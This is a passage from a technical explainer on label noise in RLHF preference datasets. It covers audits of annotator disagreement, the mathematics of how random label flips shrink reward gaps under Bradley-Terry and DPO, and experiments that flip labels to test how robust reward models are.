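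When the new annotators disagreed with each other, the main reasons were different thresholds (37%), different criteria (29%) and subjectivity (28%). When they agreed that both answers were bad, the reason was harmful suggestions in 39% of cases and wrong or irrelevant content in 36%. The original annotators had no "both are bad" option and had to choose anyway, so fixing those labels would have required adding that option rather than finding better annotators.

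All eight models contradicted the label in 64% of the plain mistakes, so the team reversed every label in the dataset that all eight contradicted. They removed harmlessness pairs on which only a few models agreed with the label, because both answers were often bad, and kept the rest. Then they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the original and the cleaned data and had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers to 100 prompts. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied on 77% of them. Counting ties makes this result look stronger than it is. Two equally good models that tied on half the prompts would each win or tie on 75%.

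Yeh and colleagues also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but they tested the first model on the original test set and the second on a cleaned one. If the first model had disagreed with the 7% of labels that the committee reversed, reversing them would by itself have raised its score to about 79%. Removing difficult pairs would have raised it further. Better training may therefore explain little or none of the increase.

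The larger problem is circularity, since the reward models used to check the human labels were trained on human labels. Reward models often learn from similar data and may share biases, so their errors may not be independent. If the errors were independent and each of the eight models was wrong on a quarter of pairs, all eight would be wrong together on only about one pair in 65,000, and a unanimous vote against a label would be nearly conclusive. But if all eight score long answers too highly, they will vote against a correct label for a good short one, and reversing that label will add their bias to the dataset. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored one response clearly higher on pairs that divided people, so a unanimous vote does not show that people would agree.

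GPT-4o may share some of the committee's preferences, so its verdict is not fully independent of the committee's. The 160 human relabellings are a more independent check, though a small one. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may diverge from human preferences. They also suggest using the committee more safely, by asking annotators to recheck any label that every model contradicts.

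### Labels with no preference behind them

Relabelling can correct a mistake only if the annotator has a preference to get right. Ghafouri and colleagues place labels on a spectrum according to how much information they carry about what the annotator wants. Non-attitudes carry none, constructed preferences, which the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out, carry some, and genuine preferences carry the most. Measurement artefacts, such as misreading an answer or misusing the scale, are a separate problem with the task. The researchers propose telling these apart by repeating items, rewording them, reversing the order of answers and comparing judgements on related items.

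The researchers first looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries. In 44 cases, a person had given identical answers from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

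These cases show that people contradict themselves, but not how often, because the sample contains only contradictions. The researchers also classified the cases partly by content. They assumed that a greeting gives people little to have a preference about, so their finding that all inconsistent ratings of greetings were non-attitudes follows partly from that assumption.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, and their ratings can be used to test whether wording matters. Two prompts asked in different words how to reverse-engineer an app for security research. 22% of annotators gave the two prompts ratings more than 30 points apart, but the individual shifts cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. Two other prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. For these, 24% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, and the averages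 were 80 and 65. If the two reactor prompts are equivalent, one wording raised ratings across the group, which is a systematic error.

Ghafouri and colleagues gave each annotator an inconsistency score and split the group at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and they report that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If errors were symmetric around the true rating, removing the noisiest annotators would make the averages more precise without shifting them in a particular direction. Here the averages shifted towards "harmful", so a model trained on everyone's ratings would learn a more permissive standard than one trained only on the consistent half's.

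The inconsistency score doesn't use repeated items, but divides the variation in a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variation expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone who gives every prompt in a theme 100 counts as perfectly consistent, while someone who gives the mild prompts 20 and the dangerous ones 90 counts as less consistent, although they may be judging more carefully. Removing the "inconsistent" half may therefore remove people who make finer distinctions or who are more lenient.

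Random answers could also produce the shift. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who answers at random averages about 50. If most prompts deserve a higher rating, that person will look lenient even though their errors are unrelated to the content.

The defender could also cite the paper's simulations, in which removing either half of the annotators changed some majority verdicts. With five annotators drawn at a time, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the draws came only from the consistent half and for 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. It isn't clear how these counts relate to the 18.6%, which would be 17 of about 91 prompts or the combined 28 of about 150.

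Ghafouri and colleagues answer some objections of this kind. They report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits barely predict who is inconsistent. They also argue that a model with a separate error rate for each annotator would still not distinguish a missing preference from a wording effect. But they accept that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than rating harm, and that nobody yet knows whether filtering by these diagnostics improves reward models. The reactor prompts are stronger evidence against purely random noise than the 18.6% figure, because everyone rated both versions and the average ratings still differed.

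### Auditing a dataset of 500 pairs

A useful audit of 500 pairs costs about as much as labelling them all once more.

1. Decide whose judgement counts as correct: the researchers', the users' or the annotators' own. This determines whether a difference of taste is an error.
2. Draw 100 pairs at random and have three new annotators label each one without seeing the existing label. Use a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and add a "both are bad" option. Mix in a few pairs of identical answers to catch inattention, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did in a study of how similar models' answers are. With a flip rate of 16%, about 40 of the 100 pairs will have a dissenting label.
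3. At least three days later, show the same annotators all the split pairs and 20 of the unanimous ones, with the answers in reverse order. This gives each annotator about 60 repeats, well above the 15 to 20 that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. When calculating overall consistency, count each repeated unanimous pair three times, because only a third of them return.
4. Sort the split pairs. If annotators change their minds, weak preferences suggest a near-tie and strong ones a slip. If they repeat their choices, ask for written reasons, clear up any ambiguity in the instructions and have them relabel in private. Agreement at this point suggests that the instructions were unclear, and continued disagreement suggests a genuine difference.
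5. Compare the original labels with the new ones wherever the new annotators firmly agree. Record the error rate, and check whether the wrong labels favour a common feature such as length.
6. Report each cause with its uncertainty and keep the individual labels. If 12 of 40 split pairs turn out to be near-ties, their share is 30%, with a standard error of about seven points.
7. Run several reward models on the other 400 pairs, and send any label that all of them contradict to a person for rechecking. Do not reverse it automatically.

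## Working out what random label flips do to training

If a fifth of the labels in a dataset are wrong, but the errors favour no particular kind of answer, a model can still learn which answers are better. Random flips reduce the majority for the better answer without reversing it. However, they also shrink reward gaps, and developers need more labels to reach the same accuracy.

Take one pair of summaries, and let p be the probability that an attentive annotator prefers B to A. A slip then reverses the choice with probability ε, whatever the summaries contain. The dataset records B if the annotator preferred B and did not slip, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or preferred A and slipped, which has probability ε(1 − p). The probability that the label names B is therefore

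q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

When ε is below ½, 1 − 2ε is positive, so q lies on the same side of ½ as p. If most attentive annotators prefer B, most labels will name B. At ε = ½, each label is equally likely to name either answer, and above ½, most labels name the worse answer.

### Why reward gaps shrink

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two reward scores equals the log-odds of the preference, ln[p/(1 − p)]. A reward model trained only on noisy labels minimises its loss on this pair when the gap is ln[q/(1 − q)]. A flip rate of 20% changes the gaps as follows.

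| Attentive annotators preferring B | Reward gap | Labels naming B | Learned gap | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 59% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 | 54% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 | 29% |
| 100% | unlimited | 80% | 1.39 | – |

Random flips shrink large reward gaps the most. At a flip rate of 20%, a fifth of the labels mark A as better even if every attentive annotator prefers B, so the odds in the data never exceed 4 to 1. In general, the learned gap cannot exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the flip rate. This limit is 2.94 at a flip rate of 5% and 0.41 at 40%.

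The cap arises from the individual training steps. Each label naming B raises the gap and each label naming A lowers it, in proportion to the probability the model currently gives the opposite label. Suppose the model has reached the correct gap of 4.60 for the 99% pair. The 79.4% of labels that name B now have a weight of 0.01 each, because the model already gives B a probability of 0.99. The 20.6% that name A have a weight of 0.99 each, so the gap falls until the upward and downward effects balance at 1.35.

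Survey researchers use such flips deliberately. In randomised response, people answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully only with a set probability, so no single answer reveals much about them. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Ray Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) applies the method to preference labels. The method's privacy budget, a limit on how much one answer can reveal, equals ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is also the cap on the learned gap. At a flip rate of 20%, seeing one label can change an observer's odds about the annotator's real choice by at most a factor of four.

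Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that the noisy log-odds are at most 1 − ε times the original ones, or 80% here. The table shows a larger reduction. For gaps close to zero, the noisy log-odds are 1 − 2ε times the original ones, or 60%, and this percentage falls as the gap grows.

### What the policy does with smaller gaps

The best policy weights each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), so smaller reward gaps keep it closer to the reference. If β is 1 and the reference policy writes A and B equally often, the best policy for the 80% pair writes B 80% of the time with clean labels and 68% of the time with a fifth of them flipped. The flips lower its KL divergence from the reference from 0.19 to 0.07 and reduce its gain in true reward over the reference to 60% of the gain with clean labels.

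With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of B are about a million to one with clean labels and 1,900 to one with noisy ones. Both policies produce B practically every time, so the flips do almost no harm here if the reward model has learned the noisy preference accurately. DPO gives the same figures because it has the same optimum.

Random flips thus act rather like a larger β. For small gaps at a flip rate of 20%, the effect is the same as multiplying β by 1.67 (1/0.6). Developers who choose β by the quality of the resulting answers may partly undo the noise without knowing it is there. They cannot undo it completely, because a training run has only one β and each pair needs a different correction. To restore the clean policy from a starting β of 1, they would need 0.54 for the 80% pair and 0.29 for the 99% pair.

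### Whether rankings survive beyond a single pair

A policy can improve even when the gaps between learned rewards are badly wrong. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a learned reward rank-preserving if it orders every pair of answers the same way as the true reward. They prove that the best policy for any rank-preserving reward earns more true reward on average than the reference policy. The proof assumes that the answers are not all equally good and that the reference policy gives each of them some probability.

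The theorem holds because exp(r/β) is larger for better answers whenever the ranking is right, so probability moves from worse answers to better ones. The sizes of the reward gaps affect only how much probability moves. The theorem guarantees an improvement over the reference policy, which is much weaker than guaranteeing the best policy.

A reward model trained on flipped labels with the ordinary logistic loss may not preserve the whole ranking, even though the formula for q shows that the majority preference survives within each pair. A reward model gives every answer one score, so the gaps between scores have to add up. If B is 2 points above A and C is 2 points above B, then C is 4 points above A. Random flips compress the gaps implied by the labels so that they no longer add up. At a flip rate of 20%, each gap of 2 becomes 0.99 and the gap of 4 becomes 1.32, but the scores would require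 1.97. No set of scores can match the label frequencies for all three pairs, so the model can only fit them approximately.

The compromise usually preserves the order of the answers, but it can change that order when some answers are compared only through other answers. For example, annotators might compare four summaries of one post in three pairings, many times each: the fair summary with the weak one, the good one with the fair one, and the excellent one with the weak one.

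| Summary | True score | Score learned at a 20% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 2 | 0.99 |
| Good | 4 | 1.97 |
| Excellent | 5 | 1.36 |

The model ranks the good summary above the excellent one, even though the majority label is correct for every comparison in the data. The flips compressed the excellent summary's single large gap to nearly the cap, while the good summary reached its score in two moderate steps that lost less. Clean labels would have recovered the true scores exactly, but more noisy labels for the same pairs would not help. If annotators also compared the excellent summary with the good one, as often as they made each of the other comparisons, the model would score the excellent summary higher, but only by about 0.33.

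With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that writes all four summaries equally often, the trained policy would prefer the good summary to the excellent one by more than 400 to 1. Its summaries would have a true score of about 4, which is still a large improvement on the reference average of 2.75 but about one point lower than it would be without the flips.

The example is invented, but indirect comparison is normal in practice. Most prompts have only one labelled pair, and a reward model connects these pairs through features shared by answers to different prompts. Nishimori and colleagues prove that random flips leave rankings unchanged, given unlimited data in which any two answers may be compared, but their proof is for symmetric losses. These losses belong with the remedies and do not include the logistic loss used for reward models and DPO.

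### How many more labels noise requires

The results so far assume unlimited labels. With a limited number, the shrinking majority is harder to detect. If 60% of attentive annotators prefer B, the majority is 10 percentage points above an even split. The standard error of a share estimated from n labels is about 50/√n points, so about 100 labels put that margin two standard errors above zero. A flip rate of 20% cuts the margin to six points and leaves the standard error almost unchanged, so reaching two standard errors takes about 280 labels.

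If each label is flipped with probability ε, the average margin by which labels favor one response shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of that margin, so noisy data require about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor for training a policy.

| Flip rate | An 80% preference becomes | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
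|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 1.2 times |
| 16% | 70% | 2.2 times |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 62% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 56% | 25 times |
| 45% | 53% | 100 times |

Random flips increase the number of labels needed for training. The increase is modest at the flip rates that agreement figures suggest, but it grows steeply as the flip rate approaches one half. At a 16% flip rate, 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 4,600 clean ones.

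The agreement rate A also gives an estimate of how many more labels random flips make necessary. If two annotators err independently at the same rate ε, then 2A − 1 equals (1 − 2ε)², so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(2A − 1). Agreement of 73% gives a factor of 2.2, and Anthropic's 63% gives 3.8. Both figures probably overstate the effect of slips, since Bradley-Terry choices alone produce some disagreement.

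Chowdhury and colleagues measure a policy by its shortfall, the true reward of the best policy minus that of the trained one. To keep the shortfall below Δ, their theory requires a number of labels of the order

n ≈ κd / [Δ²γ²β²(1 − 2ε)²]

Here d is the number of parameters, κ measures how well the reference policy's answers cover the relevant features, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of gaps in question. With clean labels, the last factor in the denominator is 1. The other factors cancel in the ratio of the two formulas, which is the figure in the table.

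The theory makes several assumptions that a large language model does not obviously meet. The policy must be log-linear, meaning the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a constant for each prompt. This roughly describes a network in which only the last layer learns. The labelled answers must vary along every feature, or the data can't determine some of the weights. The developers must also know ε, although in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. The result applies to a DPO loss corrected for the flip rate, so 2.2 times as many labels may not make up for a 16% flip rate under ordinary DPO, whose optimum has the shrunken gaps.

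The formula is also an upper bound, so it shows how many labels are enough and leaves open whether fewer would do. The privacy paper by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues narrows this question for a related problem, estimating the weights of a reward that is linear in fixed features. They prove that no method can bring the squared error below the order of

(d/n) · [1 + ε²/(1 − 2ε)²]

when written in terms of the flip rate. If one ignores the constants that the proof leaves open, the bracket is 1.06 at a flip rate of 16%, 5 at 40% and 21 at 45%. At low flip rates, then, this bound does not rule out a method that needs hardly any extra labels. Near one half the two bounds grow at the same rate, and no clever loss function can avoid the steep rise in cost.

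### What happens when training stops early

Developers rarely train until the loss reaches its minimum. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse training that stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. They study the uncorrected losses of DPO and related methods, which are closer to ordinary practice than the noise-corrected loss.

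The analysis uses a model of the data that is much simpler than real text. The network's internal encoding of each prompt is a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and the points form two clusters. The better response is a particular token (say, "yes") for prompts in one cluster and a different token for prompts in the other. A random flip swaps the better and worse responses in the label. The error rate is the share of new examples on which the trained policy's implied rewards rank the worse response above the better one.

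Im and Li prove that, for sufficiently separated clusters, this error is very likely to stay close to zero as long as the flip rate is below one half by a margin of the order of

[(2 + γ)/γ] · √(log N / N)

where N is the number of labels and γ now stands for how tightly the clusters are concentrated. With four times as many labels, the margin is roughly half as wide. For loose clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/[γ²(1 − 2ε)²], apart from logarithmic terms. This is the factor of Chowdhury and colleagues again, from a different model of the data and for an uncorrected loss, which makes it less likely to be an artefact of their assumptions.

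The theorem also predicts that, with enough well-separated data, the error stays nearly flat over a range of flip rates, then climbs roughly in a straight line to 50% as the rate approaches one half. A developer who flips 10% of the labels and sees no harm may be on the flat part of this curve, so the result doesn't show that labels hardly matter.

The length of the flat part depends on the model as well as the dataset. Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements about willingness to make acausal trades and desire to remove safety precautions. The distance between the average encodings of the two classes was 18.3 for the trades and 5.1 for the safety precautions, and accuracy held up to higher flip rates on the trades. On the safety statements, the instruction-tuned version of the same model had a distance of 7.2 and withstood noise better, while a smaller model had a distance of 3.3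 and did worse. These results agree with the theory, but two behaviours and three models from one family are a small sample, and the task, choosing between two fixed responses, is far easier than writing a good summary.

The same paper considers a second kind of noise, in which annotators become less certain. The probability of choosing B is σ(gap/ω), where a larger ω means more uncertainty. Setting ω = 2 halves every gap relative to the plain Bradley-Terry model, so an 80% preference becomes 67% and a 99% preference becomes 91%. A 20% flip rate would instead lower the 99% preference to 79%, because random flips are as likely on easy pairs as on hard ones, while uncertain annotators still usually get easy pairs right.

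This kind of uncertainty is a milder problem for training than random flips. It divides every gap by the same number, so the gaps have no cap, a single score per answer still fits the labels, and the four summaries would keep their correct order. Dividing β by ω would restore the clean policy exactly. Im and Li convert each level of uncertainty into an equivalent flip rate and show that their theorem still holds with small adjustments. Real annotators presumably make random mistakes and are also uncertain, so their labels will fall somewhere between the two models.

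### When the network memorises the flips

The learned gaps in these calculations are averages. Most pairs in the dataset have only one label, which on its own indicates a 100% preference for one response, so a network can learn that 68% of labels favour B only by pooling many similar comparisons.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain why this is dangerous for DPO. If the data show that B always beats A, the Bradley-Terry model assigns an infinite reward gap, and the best policy never writes A, however large the KL penalty coefficient β is. A few extra labels may not prevent this, because when the true preference for B is 80%, three annotators all choose B about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

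Flips make this worse because some of the false certainties now favour the wrong answer. With one label per pair and a flip rate of 20%, 32% of the labels on 80% pairs name A. A network that pools such pairs learns a weaker preference for B. A network with enough capacity and training time to memorise each label learns to avoid B on nearly a third of them. The result that flips only shrink the gaps does not hold in that case, because memorisation makes the gaps larger and gives many of them the wrong sign.

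According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, standard RLHF may be less exposed to this problem because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and never produces the infinite reward gaps needed to fit the labels exactly. DPO lacks this protection, although early stopping can replace some of it. This argument concerns where the optimum lies, and experiments are needed to show how close a real training run gets to it.

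Limited data and memorisation can make random flips harmful even in a toy problem. Nishimori and colleagues trained a small network for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit counted as better. With the logistic loss, its accuracy on new pairs was 90% without added flips, 74% at a flip rate of 20% and 58% at 40%. At both flip rates, most labels still favour the larger digit, so a model that pooled the labels perfectly would have lost no accuracy.

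### When flips depend on the answers

Annotators make more mistakes on difficult pairs, which breaks the assumption of a constant ε. The majority preference within a pair stays the same as long as that pair's flip rate is below one half and doesn't depend on which answer the annotator prefers. But the gaps shrink by different amounts, and shrink most for the most confusing pairs, which is another way indirect comparisons can go wrong.

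The flip rate may also depend on an answer's position, for instance if annotators are more careless when the second answer is better. Nishimori and colleagues show that these errors can count as ordinary random flips at the average rate, because swapping two answers reverses the label. In their example, the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators make no errors on those but get half of the others wrong. The equivalent flip rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

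This averaging is safe for the ranking only if each answer is equally likely to appear in either position. Nishimori and colleagues also have in mind annotators who favour GPT-4's answers over those of an older model, and in that case it can fail. Suppose GPT-4's answer always comes first and 40% of attentive annotators prefer it on some pair. If the favouritism reverses 40% of the choices against GPT-4 and none of the choices for it, the share of labels naming GPT-4's answer is

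0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64%

Most labels on this pair now favour the worse answer, even though neither error rate exceeds 40% and only 24% of the labels are wrong. Showing the answers in random order would not help if the annotators can recognise GPT-4's style. More labels would not help either, because training a reward model on a million of them would only make it more likely to score the worse answer higher.

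## Testing reward models with flipped labels

Researchers can test these predictions by reversing some of the labels in a preference dataset and training a reward model on it. With 30% of the labels flipped, reward models usually lose only a few points of accuracy. This understates the effect of the noise, because guessing already scores 50% and the test labels also contain errors. Flipping 30% of the labels usually removes about a quarter of the improvement over guessing that a model gets from training on the original labels, and occasionally far more.

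### How to run the test

1. Set aside some pairs for testing. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used Anthropic's dataset, often called HH-RLHF, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing.
2. Choose several flip rates, including 0% and 50%. At 50% the labels carry no information, so a model that still beats chance must have got its knowledge elsewhere.
3. Swap the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flip each label with a set probability, while *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes swapping a fixed number of pairs as the standard protocol. In large datasets the choice hardly matters. With 10,000 labels and a flip rate of 20%, the first method produces 2,000 flips, give or take about 40.
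4. Leave the test labels alone. If 30% of them were flipped too, a perfect model would score only 70%.
5. Repeat the training with different random seeds and with models of different sizes. Wu trained an 86-million-parameter model with five seeds and a 2-billion-parameter one with three.
6. Measure accuracy, which is the share of test pairs on which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Measure calibration too (whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right), and test the model on an outside benchmark. A common choice is RewardBench, which has pairs of answers on chat, safety and reasoning.

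The added flips come on top of errors already in the dataset. If the dataset's own flip rate is ε₀ and the experimenter flips a random share s, the total flip rate ε is given by

1 − 2ε = (1 − 2ε₀)(1 − 2s)

If 16% of the labels are wrong to begin with, flipping 30% brings the total to 36%, not 46%, because some flips correct wrong labels.

### Four datasets with 30% of the labels flipped

Shen and colleagues ran the test on HH-RLHF and three other public datasets. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, LMSYS's from people comparing chatbots, and SafeRLHF's from both humans and AI. The table shows each model's accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, as a share of its peak accuracy.

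| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that reward models are unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped. On RewardBench, scores for ordinary chat and safety also held up until about 40% were flipped. Most of the models scored too low on the harder chat and reasoning questions for a decline to show.

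The base Llama 2 model did much worse on HH-RLHF than the chat version. The chat version's earlier training included part of HH-RLHF, which gave it an advantage, but it also did better on SafeRLHF, which came out later. The figures have no error bars, so an unlucky run may explain part of the gap.

The same paper allows a rough check of the theory. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, flipping 30% of the labels should have the same effect as keeping 16% of them. When Shen and colleagues trained on parts of each dataset, models needed 10–25% of HH-RLHF to reach 95% of their full accuracy, but at least half of SafeRLHF. A 30% flip rate should therefore leave HH-RLHF models at around 95% of their full accuracy and SafeRLHF models somewhat lower. The SafeRLHF results fit this, but all four models lost more on HH-RLHF than the rule predicts. The networks may have memorised some of the flips, which does harm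 that a smaller dataset would not.

### Correcting for chance

If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, random guessing keeps 71% of that peak (50/70). The percentages in the table therefore run from about 71% to 100%, and a result of 78.9% is close to the bottom. A fairer measure is the share of the gain over chance that survives:

(accuracy with flips − 50%) / (peak accuracy − 50%)

Shen and colleagues plot the peak accuracies without listing them, so the correction needs an assumed peak.

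| Share of peak accuracy kept | Gain kept if the peak is 65% | If it is 70% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.9% (lowest of the 16 results) | 9% | 26% | 44% |
| 93.0% (median) | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| 95.4% (highest) | 80% | 84% | 88% |

With a peak accuracy of 70%, the worst result is 55%, which retains about a quarter of the original gain over chance (50%). The median model retains about three quarters. The models usually keep most of what they learned, but "unaffected" is too strong a description.

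The correction can be applied to Wu's results without guessing the peak accuracy. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 points at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. At a flip rate of 50%, it fell by 17.4 points to the chance level of 50%, so its accuracy without added flips must have been about 67.4%.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, ran a similar test with Llama-3.1-8B and the graded preferences in HelpSteer2. They replaced some of the labels with random ones and measured accuracy on RewardBench. A random label has the correct direction half the time, so replacing half of the labels weakens the signal about as much as flipping a quarter of them.

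| Experiment | Flip rate | Accuracy | Share of peak | Share of gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, 86 million parameters | 10% | 66.5% | 99% | 95% |
| | 20% | 64.9% | 96% | 86% |
| | 30% | 62.9% | 93% | 74% |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, 8 billion | 12.5% (equivalent) | 80.4% | 95% | 89% |
| | 25% (equivalent) | 75.7% | 90% | 75% |
| | 37.5% (equivalent) | 72.2% | 86% | 65% |

The two experiments used different models, data and tests, but both show a gradual decline that starts well below 30% noise. But differences of a few points in the second experiment mean little. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label one step up or down the scale, the average RewardBench score was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. The reasoning score was 88.1%, up from 72.6% when they moved only three quarters of the labels. More noise is unlikely to have caused that improvement, so results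 probably vary a lot from run to run.

A reward model can also score well on an outside benchmark without learning much from the labels. *PaTaRM* (2025) compares a standard Bradley-Terry reward model with one that judges answers against written criteria. At a flip rate of 50%, the standard model did no better than chance on RewardBench, while the other scored much higher. The paper attributes this to the new training signal. But labels flipped at that rate carry no information about which answer is better, so any gain over chance must come from the language model's earlier training or from the criteria.

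The new model also did better with 10–20% of labels flipped than with none. The paper attributes this to mild noise stopping a model from relying on superficial patterns. Wu found the opposite, with the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rising from 0.16 with no added flips to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%. The model trained on 50% flips still tended to rank longer answers higher, although it could not have learned this from its labels.

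### Errors in the test labels

Leaving the test labels alone does not make them correct. Suppose a share δ of them are wrong at random, and let a be the model's true accuracy and m its measured accuracy. The earlier formula for agreement between two annotators applies here too, with the model and the test labels as the two judges:

2m − 1 = (1 − 2δ)(2a − 1)

With 16% of test labels wrong, a perfect reward model scores 84%, and a model that is right on 90% of pairs scores 77%. Each percentage point drop in true accuracy lowers measured accuracy by about 0.7 points.

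By this formula, random errors in the test labels reduce a model's gain over chance by the same factor whether or not its training labels were flipped. The factor cancels in the ratio of the two gains, but not in the share of peak accuracy. Suppose flips in the training data reduce a model's true accuracy from 90% to 74%. With perfect test labels, it keeps 82% of its peak. If 30% of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy falls only from 66% to 59.6%, so it appears to keep 90%.

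A dataset can look robust to noise simply because its test labels are bad. Shen and colleagues suggest that better preference datasets tolerate more label noise, but their measure can't distinguish this tolerance from the effects of noisy test labels or low peak accuracy. For example, LMSYS scores well in their table, but it contains votes on open-ended questions where people may often disagree.

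If the test labels in HH-RLHF have a flip rate of 24.5%, as estimated earlier from Anthropic's 63% agreement, the same formula suggests that the true accuracy of Wu's model fell from 84% to 75% at 30% flips. That nine-point loss is twice the measured 4.5. Wu uses the same 63% to estimate the dataset's existing noise at only 10–15%. But the researchers and crowdworkers disagreed on 37% of pairs, so their flip rates must average at least 18.5%. Wu's estimate could hold only if the researchers made more mistakes than the crowdworkers.

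Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a much higher estimate in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used a program called Cleanlab, which flagged 39% of labels in HH-RLHF, 6% in UltraFeedback and 1.4% in SafeRLHF as suspicious. If 39% of the HH-RLHF test labels were wrong at random, no model could be expected to score above 61%, yet Wu's scored 67%. The discrepancy probably arises because Pan and colleagues treated each answer as a separate sample, labelled good or bad. A decent answer that lost to a better one then looks mislabelled even though the comparison was correct. The low figure for UltraFeedback doesn't prove that its labels are good either, because an AI annotator can make the same mistake so consistently that nothing looks suspicious. Wu notes that fixing a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

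All of this assumes that the errors in the test labels are random. If annotators wrongly favour long answers in both the training and the test data, and a model learns the same bias, its measured accuracy rises while its true accuracy falls.

### Why accuracy falls so little

Shen and colleagues explain the small drop in accuracy by looking at the reward model's predicted probabilities. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probability that the preferred answer would win moved towards 50% but mostly stayed on the same side of it. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% the prediction falls, so a prediction that drops from 95% to 55% still counts as correct. The theory predicts this pattern, since random flips shrink reward gaps much more readily than they reverse them.

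Flipping labels even improved calibration. Shen and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping predictions by probability, comparing each group's average probability with the share of its predictions that were correct, and averaging the differences. For Llama 2 Chat trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, the error fell from 0.183 with no added flips to 0.086 at a flip rate of 30%.

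The improvement in calibration is largely accidental. If a reward model trained on the original labels gives a group of answers a 95% chance of winning, but only 75% of them are preferred, its calibration error is 20 points. A flip rate of 30% lowers the predicted chance from 95% to 68% (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95). If the model is then right on 72% of these pairs, the error is only four points. The model has become less accurate, but its probabilities are closer to its accuracy. As Shen and colleagues point out, a model that gives every answer a 50% chance has no calibration error. Dividing all the scores by a constant greater than 1 would also lower the model's confidence, without reducing its accuracy.

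Wu's results show that many predictions can change while accuracy stays nearly constant. At a flip rate of 10%, the smaller model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained without added flips, although its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. This implies that about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. At a flip rate of 30%, 20.4% of rankings changed, about 12.5% for the worse and 8% for the better. The flips did not cause all of these changes, because two models trained on identical labels with different seeds would also disagree on some pairs.

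Most of the reversals probably happened on pairs where the model was already unsure. Wu found that confident correct predictions fell from 39% of test pairs to almost none at a flip rate of 50%, while confident wrong ones did not become more common.

The average reward gap is a more sensitive measure than accuracy. Wu estimates that it halves at a flip rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. A model that fitted the label frequencies exactly would lose at least half of each gap by a flip rate of 25%, so the larger model cannot have fitted them exactly. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, but this comparison is weak evidence because the two models also differ in architecture. Shen and colleagues also found that the plain 7-billion-parameter model was the least robust on three of their four datasets.

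### Flips on easy and difficult pairs

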